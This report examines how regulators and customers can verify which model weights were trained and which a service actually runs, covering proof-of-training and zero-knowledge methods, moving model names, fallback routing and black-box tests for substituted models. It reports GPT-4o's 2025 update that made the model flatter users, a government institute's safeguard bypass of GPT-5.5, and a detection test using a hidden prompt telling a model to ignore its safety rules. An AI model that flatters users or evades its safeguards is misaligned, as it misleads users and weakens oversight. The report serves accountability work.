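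The rounding log is the main obstacle at larger scale. For GPT-2, it took about 20 MB per 512-token step. At that rate, a run on 10 trillion tokens would need about 390 petabytes, even for a model that small. Developers also train every large model across many machines, a case that Srivastava and colleagues leave to future work.

### Recording every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) does the re-runs during training, which avoids storing checkpoints for the audit. At every update, the software records a hash of the data and a short fingerprint of the weights before and after. It signs each record and links it to the previous one. It also repeats a random 1% of the updates while the weights are still in memory. Someone who later receives the records can check them without repeating the training.

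On a model with 2.02 billion parameters, this made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use 1.11 times as much memory. The chance of detecting cheating rises with the number of false updates. If the software repeats 1% of updates, it has a 99% chance of missing a single false update, but only a 5% chance of missing all of 300. In the experiments, it caught nearly every attack that involved enough undeclared data to affect the model.

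The weak point is that the software runs on the trainer's own machines. Liu and Sharma hide its signing program inside heavily scrambled code and assume that the trainer can't copy or alter it. This protection may be good enough for a research leaderboard, one of their intended uses, but a developer facing a fine of 3% of its turnover would have much more reason to try to break it.

An independent training platform could also write the record. The platform in *AIBoMGen* (2026) runs the training job, then signs hashes of the dataset and the finished model. So far it handles only fairly simple tasks on tables and images. This approach would add little if a developer trained on its own cluster, because the platform would not be independent.

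### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Most of these methods require someone to see the developer's data and weights. Shavit suggests running the checks on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer first hands over only hashes, and later loads the matching files onto the cluster.

A zero-knowledge proof would make the cluster unnecessary, because it shows that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. But the developer has to express every multiplication and rounding as equations, and proving them takes far longer than doing the calculation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that training is especially hard to prove because it consists of so many steps, each depending on the last.

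In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) built ZkAudit, which proves the full link from data to weights. The developer commits to each item in the dataset, uses public randomness to set the training order, proves every update, and publishes a commitment to the final weights. Anyone can then propose a question about the data or the model, such as whether a particular work was in the training set, and the developer can answer with another proof.

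ZkAudit took between 47.5 and 328 seconds to prove a training step on one image, depending on the precision, and each proof took about 10 milliseconds to check. The cheapest complete audits cost $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. ZkAudit keeps the weights secret but reveals the model's architecture. It also can't detect tampering with the data that happened before the developer committed to it.

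A later system, Kaizen, proves training steps for an image network with about 10 million parameters. Srivastava and colleagues put the time at 22 minutes per step, while *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives about 15. Even at 15 minutes per step, proving as many steps as in Choi's GPT-2 run would take more than six months. Model A has 100,000 times as many parameters as the image network.

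Fine-tuning is easier to prove if the developer trains only an adapter and leaves the base model fixed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls this the natural starting point and describes how developers can fold the proofs for individual steps into one certificate. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) cites a system for verifiable fine-tuning that needs 16.8 seconds per step and produces proofs of 4 to 6 MB. At that speed, 1,000 steps would take less than five hours.

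Liang and colleagues handle much larger models by proving how well a finished checkpoint predicts test texts. The developer commits to the checkpoint before the auditor chooses the texts. The main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof doesn't cover training, so proving time doesn't depend on the length of training, and a developer could pass with a copy of someone else's model. The method could tie a test result to a hash, but it can't support a compute figure.

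| Method | What it checks | Largest model tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Whether checkpoints fit the declared data | 1 billion parameters | From 1.3% of training compute, plus any re-runs |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Exact re-runs on different GPUs | 117 million | 1.2–1.4 times normal training time |
| Liu and Sharma | Every update recorded, 1% repeated | 2.02 billion | Up to 1.19 times normal training time |
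| ZkAudit | Every update, in zero knowledge | Image classifiers and recommenders | 47.5–328 seconds per image |
| Kaizen | Every update, in zero knowledge | About 10 million | 15–22 minutes per step |
| Liang and colleagues | A finished checkpoint's test result | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations |

None of these tests used a model anywhere near a trillion parameters. Some researchers are optimistic, as in the June 2026 paper *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang. But a regulator with the legal power to inspect a developer's records doesn't need the secrecy that zero-knowledge proofs provide. Re-running a few segments of training at the developer's own site would take far less computation, and developers could start keeping the necessary records now. Zero-knowledge proofs would be more valuable between rival governments,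 or for showing the public something that only the regulator could otherwise check.

### Branches and merges

A released model's history is usually more like a family tree than a chain. A developer might post-train one base model in five ways, drop three of the results and average the other two. Each branch can have its own chain, whose first record contains the hash of the checkpoint it started from. The filing then needs the records for every ancestor of the released weights, but can leave out the abandoned branches.

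Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own answers, makes post-training harder to verify. The developer can't commit to the data in advance because the model hasn't generated it yet. Choi and colleagues exclude this kind of training from their protocol for that reason, and Shavit left it as an open problem. A developer could still hash each batch of answers and scores during training. An auditor could then re-run the update from the recorded answers and check whether the earlier checkpoint was likely to have generated them. These records would be weaker evidence than a data order fixed before training.

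*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) deals with customers who pay a company to fine-tune its closed model. The company records the values passing between blocks of layers and gives the customer hashes of those values. The customer can later choose a few layers and steps to be re-run inside a protected area of a chip, where neither side can interfere. The system also covers the model's answers. Liu reports that its overhead is 14% to 83%.

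Merging is easier to verify than training. Averaging the June and August branches of Model A requires only the two sets of weights and the proportions, so an auditor can repeat it in minutes. The record should contain the hashes of both sets of weights, the proportions and the code. If an honest developer failed to record the merge, an auditor could suspect them of splicing two runs together, because both make the weights seem to jump between two checkpoints.

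### Distillation and synthetic data

A checkpoint chain for A-1 Mini, the small model trained on A-1's answers, could pass every check without showing where the model's abilities came from. The starting weights would be random and every segment would re-run correctly, but the training text would include A-1's answers without identifying A-1 as their source.

How easily an auditor could discover the teacher depends on the type of distillation. In some methods, the small model learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. If the teacher calculates these during training, the auditor can't re-run a segment without loading the teacher, so the developer has to reveal it. If the developer instead saved the teacher's answers as text before training, the auditor can re-run the segment using that text, without the teacher.

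All synthetic data has the same problem, because a hash identifies the text but doesn't show who or what wrote it. So the developer should also record the generating model's hash, the prompts and the sampling settings for each synthetic dataset. An auditor could then load that model and check whether it was likely to have produced a sample of the text. Anthropic could use such hashes to tell a regulator which unreleased models generated data for Claude Opus 5, without revealing anything about them to the public.

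If the synthetic data came from another company's API, the developer has only a model name and perhaps a bill. It can't supply a hash of the model because it never received one, and the provider may have since withdrawn the model. The developer can at most keep the requests and responses, with the provider's signature if there is one.

### Someone else's base model

In March 2026, the company behind the coding tool Cursor announced a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. A user noticed Kimi's name in a model identifier, and Cursor's Lee Robinson then confirmed that Composer 2 had started from an open-source base. Robinson said the base accounted for about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, said that not mentioning Kimi in the announcement was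 "a miss".

If Robinson's figure is right, Cursor used about three times as much compute as the original training, far above the EU's one-third threshold for modifiers. The EU's documentation form would also require Cursor to name Kimi as a dependency. But a form that omitted Kimi would look the same as one for a model trained from scratch, and Cursor could easily have removed Kimi's name from the identifier.

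A checkpoint chain would make the omission much harder. If Cursor had claimed a random start, an auditor could have asked for the seed and recalculated the starting weights. The statistical comparisons of weights described earlier would be a separate check. If Cursor had declared the base, its chain would have begun with the hash of Moonshot's public files, which anyone can download and compare. Re-running segments from there could support Robinson's estimate of Cursor's own share of the compute.

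The remaining quarter would depend on Moonshot's records. *Proof-of-Learning* requires a base model to have its own proof, which may depend on an earlier one. Moonshot has no obvious reason to keep such records for its users' regulators. Without them, a filing for a model like Composer 2 could identify the base exactly but would still rely on Moonshot's word for how much compute and what data went into it.

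## One product name, many sets of weights

Even a complete training record for a model like Composer 2 would only show how a particular set of files was produced, while Cursor's users pick a name from a menu. Companies change the files behind a name to fix faults, save money and test new versions on live users, and sometimes they change them by accident.

### Names that move

An API alias is a model name that the provider can point to a newer version. In June 2023 OpenAI did this with "gpt-4" and kept both the old and new versions available under dated names. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions and found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84% to 51%. A customer who requested "gpt-4" could have seen the answers change without having changed anything.

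Providers now advise developers to use snapshots if they need consistency, but their promises differ. Anthropic keeps the same weights behind each model ID until it retires the model, after which requests fail. OpenAI tells developers that a snapshot locks in one version. Google wrote in its Gemini API documentation in late 2025 that stable models "usually don't change", and that names ending in "latest" would move to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. Because "usually" allows exceptions, a regulator couldn't rely on a stable Gemini name to identify the weights unless Google also recorded those exceptions.

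Chatbot users can't choose a snapshot. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI had post-trained the model again, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance. Late on 27 April it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous weights, which took about 24 hours.

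Within a few days, the name "GPT-4o" referred to the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a different system prompt, and then the old weights again. Someone who saved a worrying conversation on 28 April couldn't tell which had produced it. OpenAI's dated API snapshots of the main GPT-4o model were all from 2024, so none matched the new, flattering version. A filing for "GPT-4o" would have covered that version by name, but any test results in it would have come from other weights.

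Even a date in the name doesn't always prevent this. Google had offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to developers as gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25. On 6 May 2025 it released a newer preview, dated 05-06, and redirected requests for the March name to the May weights. Google announced the redirect and told developers that "no action is required". Some of them complained on Google's forum because they had chosen the dated name to avoid this kind of change. In late June Google redirected both preview names to the stable release, so the March name had by then pointed to three versions of the model.

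A filing that listed the March name would have looked exact but been wrong from May, though Google could fairly reply that these models were only previews. If Google had let requests for the old name fail, as Anthropic does, developers would have had to update their software, but nobody would have mistaken the new weights for the old ones.

Keeping the same product name across updates can also make it unclear which version a published result describes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a ChatGPT model as released in May. OpenAI replaced that model in August, and its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) compares the replacement with a "GPT-5.5 Instant June Update" on tests of disallowed content and mental health. For the health benchmarks, however, the comparison column is labeled "GPT-5.5 Instant", and all twelve figures match those in the May card, including the average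 answer length.

OpenAI most likely reused the May results. If so, the August card compares the new models with the June weights on some tests and with the May weights on others, which would contradict the card's notice that figures for earlier models come from "the latest versions of those models". Even where the notice is accurate, a score for GPT-5.2 in a 2026 card may belong to different weights from the ones OpenAI launched under that name.

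### Tests on a different checkpoint

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, the model ranked second on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The ranked version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, had been tuned for conversation and wasn't the one people could download. Meta's announcement mentioned an "experimental chat version", but LMArena said the company should have made the difference clearer. LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd.

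*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena before the launch, so it had many to choose from. A hash beside the score would have let anyone who downloaded Maverick see that LMArena had ranked a different file. LMArena could correct the ranking because the released weights were open. If Maverick had been closed, LMArena could have tested only the version Meta chose to serve.

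Developers of closed models now disclose some similar mismatches themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 describe what outside testers received:

| Released model | Tester | What the tester had |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Two pre-release checkpoints, slightly different from the deployed model |
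| GPT-5.5 | CAISI and UK AISI, the US and British government testing institutes | A "representative launch checkpoint" and one that refused less often |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, which tests for deceptive behaviour | A representative checkpoint of the final model, and an earlier one |
| Mythos 5 | UK AISI | Early checkpoints for cybersecurity tests, and a pre-release checkpoint for tests of misaligned behaviour |
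| Fable 5 | Participants in a public contest to defeat the cybersecurity safeguards | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards |

The companies also run some of their own tests on earlier weights. Anthropic used an earlier version of Mythos 5, with its safety training removed, for red-teaming and for its automated tests on known biological weapons. It expected this version's dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar to the final model's, but didn't compare the two directly. It used the final model for its automated tests on novel biological weapons.

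OpenAI ran its cybersecurity tests for the August versions of GPT-5.6 on "near-final, representative checkpoints". It says it did no new training designed to advance cyber capabilities between those checkpoints and the launch, but training for another purpose, such as writing better code, could also make a model better at finding vulnerabilities. To judge whether a checkpoint was representative, an inspector would need its hash and a record of the later training.

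The main reason for these mismatches is probably the schedule. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, and OpenAI released it on 23 April. If testers had to wait for the final weights, the developer would have to delay the release or give them less time, and would have less chance to act on their findings. A sensible compromise is to test early and repeat the main tests later. According to OpenAI, SecureBio planned to do this with the deployed GPT-5.5. UK AISI did something similar when it assessed Mythos 5, rerunning its misalignment tests on the released versions of the older Claude models it used for comparison.

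Testers can also have the right weights but the wrong safeguards. UK AISI took six hours to find a way around GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the method worked on every malicious request OpenAI had provided. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but UK AISI couldn't verify that the final set worked because the version it received had a configuration problem, which a hash of the weights wouldn't have revealed.

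Similar names can also make one release's test results seem to apply to the next when they don't. UK AISI didn't receive Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute's findings on Mythos 5 are therefore evidence about the earlier model.

### One name for two versions on sale

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna for ChatGPT. Codex, its coding product, and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions under the same names. In the system card, OpenAI adds the month to the names to tell the versions apart, and notes that the August models "are distinct from, and do not replace" the earlier ones.

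Readers of the card therefore know that two models are called Sol. But someone who reports a problem with "GPT-5.6 Sol" also has to mention the product and the date, and a company that uses Sol in both ChatGPT and Codex may not realise that its employees are using different models.

In OpenAI's tests on challenging biology prompts about research that could be used for good or harm, the July version of Sol gave an acceptable answer 91.1% of the time and the August version 94.5%. OpenAI considers the two results "on par", and the gap may partly be chance, but it could matter to an investigator trying to find out why the model answered a particular request.

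Some of the August safety case relies on tests of the July model. OpenAI didn't test the August version for its ability to speed up AI research, because Sol's capabilities were similar to those of the July release on several other evaluations. It also skipped a test on designing the outer shells of viruses, because two related tests had settled the overall rating. For that test, it referred readers to the July score. It's reasonable not to repeat every test after a small update, but a report that reuses earlier results should give the hash of the weights behind each result, so that a regulator can see which results describe the version on sale.

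A filing for "GPT-5.6 Sol" would cover both versions by name, and under the EU's lifecycle rule they are probably one model. If the filing contained only the July hash, it would identify the weights in Codex but not those in ChatGPT.

### One set of weights under several names

The names in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 family don't show which models share weights. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, but it works on several attempts at an answer in parallel. GPT-5.5 Instant is a separate model. In the Instant card, OpenAI calls the original GPT-5.5 "GPT-5.5 Thinking" to avoid confusion.

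OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as good evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro. But on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 scored below the 80% expert baseline when refusals counted as failures, while Pro scored 81.67%. On a biochemistry test, Pro scored 39% and GPT-5.5 scored 32%. One hash would correctly cover both products in a filing, but a capability result would also have to specify the setting used in the test.

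Mythos 5 and Fable 5 also share weights, as Anthropic has stated since their release. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes plans for a third configuration that would give a small number of biology researchers access without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. The two names would then cover at least three sets of safeguards. A single filing could describe the weights for all of them, as long as it also listed who could use each configuration.

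### When another model answers

When a safety classifier flags a request to Fable 5 in Anthropic's own apps, the request goes to a Claude Opus model and the user gets a notice. In the API, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a reason. Developers can instead choose automatic fallback, and the response then records that another model answered. Some other Claude products always use fallback and log each case.

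This is unusually good disclosure, because the customer learns about the switch when it happens. A developer who saves the responses can later separate Fable 5's answers from the other model's.

The fallback model can also change while the product name stays the same. For its apps, Anthropic defines the fallback as "the most recent Claude Opus model". That was Opus 4.8 at launch, and Anthropic has since released Opus 5. If the rule still applies, that release changed the weights behind some of Fable 5's answers, although Fable 5's own weights stayed the same. On a help page, Anthropic describes fallback from Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 to "Opus models", without giving a version number in that sentence.

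Fallback is rare overall, but it's much more common on the topics safety testers care about. On ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get in attacking flawed software, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 Fable 5 attempts. In another set of tests, where an AI investigator tried to get Fable 5 to help with misuse, more than half the conversations fell back to Opus. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks.

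A regulator who tested Fable 5's hacking ability through Anthropic's apps would therefore mostly be measuring Opus 4.8. A reassuring result would be some evidence about the safeguards but very little about the weights in Fable 5's filing. Anthropic ran cybersecurity tests on Mythos 5 with the safeguards off, which is the right way to find out what the weights it shares with Fable 5 can do. An outside tester would need the same access, or at least a count of how many answers came from each model.

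Public rankings have the same problem. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis placed Fable 5 four points ahead of Opus 4.8 on its Intelligence Index. The ranked entry was Fable 5 "with fallback to Claude Opus 4.8", so the score belongs to the combination. Anthropic, by contrast, notes that no requests fell back in a retail simulation that the company Andon Labs ran with Fable 5, so those results describe the shared Fable and Mythos weights alone.

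### A safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5 also launched with safeguards that worked very differently and were meant to make the model less useful for developing competing frontier models. In the system card's original wording, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 "will not fall back to a different model". Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

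It listed prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as possible methods. Steering vectors are sets of numbers added to a model's internal signals as it runs to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning often means training an adapter. With any of these methods, the main weight files could still have matched the hash in a filing.

Anthropic argued that the safeguard avoided helping the companies most willing to break its terms of service. It had disclosed the plan in general terms, but around page 13 of a system card of more than 300 pages. An affected researcher could not have told a weakened answer from an ordinary poor one. After researchers complained, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback to Opus.

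On 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic also rewrote the description in the system card. The card's changelog records the revision, but the main text now describes only the replacement. Anyone citing the card as evidence of how Fable 5 worked at launch has to specify the edition, for the same reason that a filing has to specify the weights.

### Copies at other companies' hosts

Once a developer publishes its weights, it can't control what other companies serve under the model's name. Hosts often quantize a model to save money, and some disclose it. In July 2024 the hosting company Together AI began offering Llama 3 in three forms: "Reference" with 16 bits per weight, "Turbo" with 8 and "Lite" with 4. Customers could choose between quality and price, and could tell from the name which version they were using.

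The copy is harder to identify when an intermediary sits between the customer and the host. OpenRouter sends requests for one model name to many different hosts, and by default it considers price when choosing among them. Customers can restrict the choice by number format, but OpenRouter's list of formats includes "unknown". A customer who sets no restriction could get answers from a 16-bit copy in the morning and a 4-bit copy in the afternoon.

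Meta's filing for a Llama model would cover the files Meta released, including any quantized copies it made itself. It wouldn't contain the hash of a copy that a host quantized later, which Meta may not know about. The host probably doesn't have to file anything either, since quantization takes far too little compute to reach the EU's threshold for modifications. Abraham and Bucknall found that most hosts don't consistently publish the precision they use, so the customer may be the only person who notices a difference.

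### The right weights, badly served

In September 2025 Anthropic reported that three faults had made Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. The company described all three as infrastructure bugs, so a hash of the weights would presumably have stayed the same throughout.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. At first, 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

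Two more faults followed on 25 August. A wrong setting on some of Anthropic's servers made models occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A separate software change triggered a hidden bug in the compiler for Google's AI chips, and this bug sometimes corrupted the choice of the next token. The faults overlapped and affected different models on different hardware, so users' reports seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic's own tests didn't clearly show the problem either, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake.

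Anthropic hadn't told customers about these changes because it didn't know it had made them. A filing for Sonnet 4 would have identified the weights correctly, but any performance figures in it would have overstated the quality of some of the answers customers received.

Deliberate changes to safeguards can have a similar effect. Fable 5 returned from its suspension in July 2026 with a new safety filter, which the Commerce Department's AI lab had tested. A columnist for the law firm Steptoe had already found the model hesitant to answer harmless patent questions about drugs, and thought it seemed "even touchier than before" after its return. If the filter is stricter, as this one person's impression suggests, it would send more requests to Opus under the same product name.

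Anthropic acknowledges that it updates system prompts and classifiers on a different schedule from its models, so it calls the safety results in Fable 5's system card "a point-in-time snapshot as of early June 2026". Filings could use the same wording.

### Why providers change things, and what it costs

Fast changes can protect users. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery overnight by editing the system prompt. If it had been required to release the fix under a new name and wait for people to switch, many would have kept using the faulty version. Aliases help in the same way, because customers who never update their software still get the improvements.

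Old versions also cost money to keep running. A snapshot needs chips to hold its weights in memory even when few people use it, and providers are short of chips. This is a good reason to retire a snapshot, but it doesn't justify sending its users to other weights under the old name. The provider could store the retired weights cheaply and reload them if an investigator needed to repeat a test.

Live experiments are harder to judge. In the August update, OpenAI reported that Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. But when OpenAI tested the new models in "online experimentation", it saw no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. The experiment provided evidence that the simulations couldn't, although OpenAI still planned to investigate why the results differed.

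If this experiment used live ChatGPT traffic before the launch, as the card suggests, some people received answers from the August weights before OpenAI had announced them. If one of those answers had contributed to a serious incident, an investigator who looked up the model on sale that day would have tested the wrong weights, unless OpenAI had recorded which users were in the experiment.

Undocumented changes also make studies hard to replicate. If a researcher had measured GPT-4o's flattery on 26 April 2025 and a critic had repeated the study a week later, the critic would have got a different result from a model with the same name. The critic might reasonably have concluded that the first researcher had made a mistake.

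None of this requires providers to stop changing their models. A server can record a hash when it loads its weights, and an automatic log wouldn't have delayed OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update by a minute. Engineers need much of the same information to trace faults like Anthropic's. The missing step is to keep the logs for as long as the filing and let an inspector see them. Different failures would need different records:

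| What goes wrong | Example | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| An alias moves to new weights | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Dated log of the weight hash behind each name |
| A dated name leads to newer weights | Gemini 2.5 Pro previews | The same log, with every redirect |
| Testers have a different checkpoint | Llama 4 Maverick; GPT-5.5 | Hash in the test report, plus the lineage from that checkpoint to the release |
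| Two versions share a name | GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and Codex | Weight hash for each product and date |
| Two names share weights | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Weight hash under both names, with the safeguards and settings for each |
| Another model answers | Fable 5 falling back to Opus | Exact version of the answering model, saved with each response |
| Hidden changes for some users | Fable 5's original safeguard | Log of adapters, steering vectors and prompt changes for each request |
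| A host serves a quantized copy | 4-bit copies of open models | The host's own hash and its conversion record |
| Faulty serving of the right weights | Claude, August 2025 | Server, software version, settings and chip type for each request |
| A trial version reaches some users | GPT-5.6 before its August launch | List of users in each experiment, with dates and weight hashes |

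## Testing from outside whether a service runs the declared model

Providers hold all the records in that table, and most customers will never see them. But a customer can send questions to A-1 and study the answers, and a regulator can do the same without giving notice. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies on the security of hosted models and found no cryptographic or hardware protection that customers could adopt on their own against a dishonest provider. Without the provider's help, anyone checking the model therefore has to rely on its answers.

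*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) summarizes an earlier comparison of auditing methods. In that comparison, asking a model what it is failed to reveal changes in its size, version or quantization. A classifier trained to recognise each model's writing also missed quantized copies. Statistical tests on many answers detected some kinds of substitution but not others. The strongest evidence came from the token probabilities that some APIs return with the text.

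### Comparing two sets of answers

A language model usually gives varying answers to the same question, so one odd answer proves little, and an auditor has to compare how often each answer appears. In a two-sample test, the auditor sends the same prompts, with the same sampling settings, to the service and to a trusted copy of the declared model, called the reference. If the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that they come from the same distribution. A good test has a low false-alarm rate (how often it flags an honest service) and high power (how often it detects a different model).

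*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) develops a test of this kind for language models. The main version asks the model to continue 25 Wikipedia excerpts, each 100 characters long, drawn from five languages. With an average of 10 answers per excerpt, the auditor has 250 answers from the service and 250 from the declared model, each up to 50 tokens long.

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are more than 10²⁵⁵ possible answers of 50 tokens. The two sets may not have a single answer in common, and counting exact matches would reveal very little. Gao and colleagues instead use a string kernel, a function that scores how similar two pieces of text are:

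k(y, y′) = the number of positions at which y and y′ have the same token

Answers to different prompts score zero. The test then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the distance between the two distributions:

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two answers from the reference, q and q′ are two from the service, and E is the average over all pairs. Suppose two reference answers agree at 12% of positions on average, as do two service answers, but a mixed pair agrees at only 9%. Measured as a share of positions, the MMD is 0.12 + 0.12 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.06. If the service ran the reference model, mixed pairs would also agree at about 12% of positions, and the MMD would be close to zero.

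To check whether 0.06 is more than chance would produce, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the MMD each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled values are as large as the real one, the service fails. This kernel only detects differences in how often each token appears at each position, so two models that matched on this but combined the tokens differently would pass.

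In simulations with 250 answers from each side, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that were quantized or had a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code, the test detected the change more than half the time after 42 training steps, even though the prompts were still Wikipedia excerpts. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, the test detected every swap between different models except some within the Llama family, where power fell to about 75%.

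### Ranking each answer against the reference

Asking a service the same 25 questions ten times each doesn't look like ordinary use. Zhu and colleagues designed a test that sends 100 prompts from real conversations and asks each only once. For each prompt:

1. The auditor gets one answer from the service and 100 from a local copy of the model.
2. The local copy scores every answer by how far down its own list of likely next tokens each token was, using the average of the logarithms of those positions.
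3. The auditor calculates the rank r = (b + U × t) / 100, where b is the number of local answers with a lower score, t is the number with the same score, and U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties.

If the service runs the same model, its answers are equally likely to rank anywhere among those the auditor generates locally, so the 100 ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A standard statistical test, the Cramér–von Mises test, checks whether they do. The service only has to return text, but the auditor needs the weights and enough hardware to run them, so in practice outsiders can test only open models.

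Zhu and colleagues measured the test's statistical power while sending from none to all of the requests to a substitute model, then averaged the results. Average power was between 39% and 64% for 4-bit copies of three small models, but only 4.9% for 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, about the same as the false-alarm rate. When a hidden system prompt told the model to ignore its safety rules, the test detected it 86% to 90% of the time.

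Customers using Model A's 8-bit copy might therefore have trouble showing that they weren't using the release weights. Gao and colleagues did detect 8-bit copies in their simulations, but they used more and longer answers, sampled with more randomness, and had the substitute handle every request.

Zhu and colleagues also tested unchanged models on a different type of GPU. Their own test wrongly rejected these models 6% to 9% of the time, and the MMD test did so 8% to 14% of the time, against a target of 5%. A regulator would want to measure the false alarm rate on the provider's hardware before relying on the 5% target.

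### Tracking probabilities over time

Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest next tokens, called log-probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitor a service by sending it the single letter "x", asking for one token and recording the log-probabilities. These vary slightly between identical requests, so they average several readings from before and after a possible change. Their measure is

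S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i in the two periods and n is the number of tokens observed. Shuffling the readings between the periods again shows whether S is larger than chance would explain.

With ten readings from each period, the log-probability test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It reliably detected a change when Chauvin and colleagues removed about 0.1% of a model's weights, while the MMD test did so only when they removed half. They measured accuracy as the chance that a changed model would score higher than an unchanged one. This was 91.5% for the log-probability test and 67% for the MMD test, compared with 50% for guessing. Hourly monitoring for a year at GPT-4.1 prices would cost about $0.14 with the log-probability test and $146 with the MMD test. Small adapters were harder to detect with every method,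 and the largest model tested had 8 billion parameters.

The main obstacle is access. Only 23% of the working endpoints (each one model at one host) on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. In September 2025 OpenAI also began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

### Fingerprints from one-word answers

When asked to choose at random, language models favor particular answers, which differ from model to model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models for a random number between 1 and 100. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53, while Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Bruckner used ten such questions in four languages to build fingerprints of 165 models, for about $34 in total.

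For each question, Bruckner compares the answers from two endpoints with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where P and Q are the shares of each answer at the two endpoints and M is their average. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the endpoints never give the same answer. Averaging over all 40 combinations of question and language gives the distance between two models.

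An auditor can set the cutoff so that the test wrongly rejects genuine models at the same rate as it wrongly accepts substitutes. That rate was 7.3% with all 40 combinations and 10.6% with eight, which take about 120 queries. If a regulator used all 40 on 1,000 endpoints, 50 of which served the wrong model, it would catch about 46 of the 50 but also flag about 69 that served the right one, so most of its flags would be wrong. The fingerprint takes few queries, so it is useful for choosing which endpoints to test at greater length.

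Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, developed a similar test for resellers. They ask five multiple-choice questions 50 times each and compare the answers with 5,000 stored ones, collected mostly from the developer's own API. They then combine the five results, giving extra weight to strong evidence on any one question. The test reached the right decision more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost at most five cents for the four models they priced.

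That figure comes from telling 16 separately named models apart, including successive versions such as GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Miao and colleagues didn't test quantized copies or unannounced updates, so it's unclear whether the method could distinguish Model A's June and August weights.

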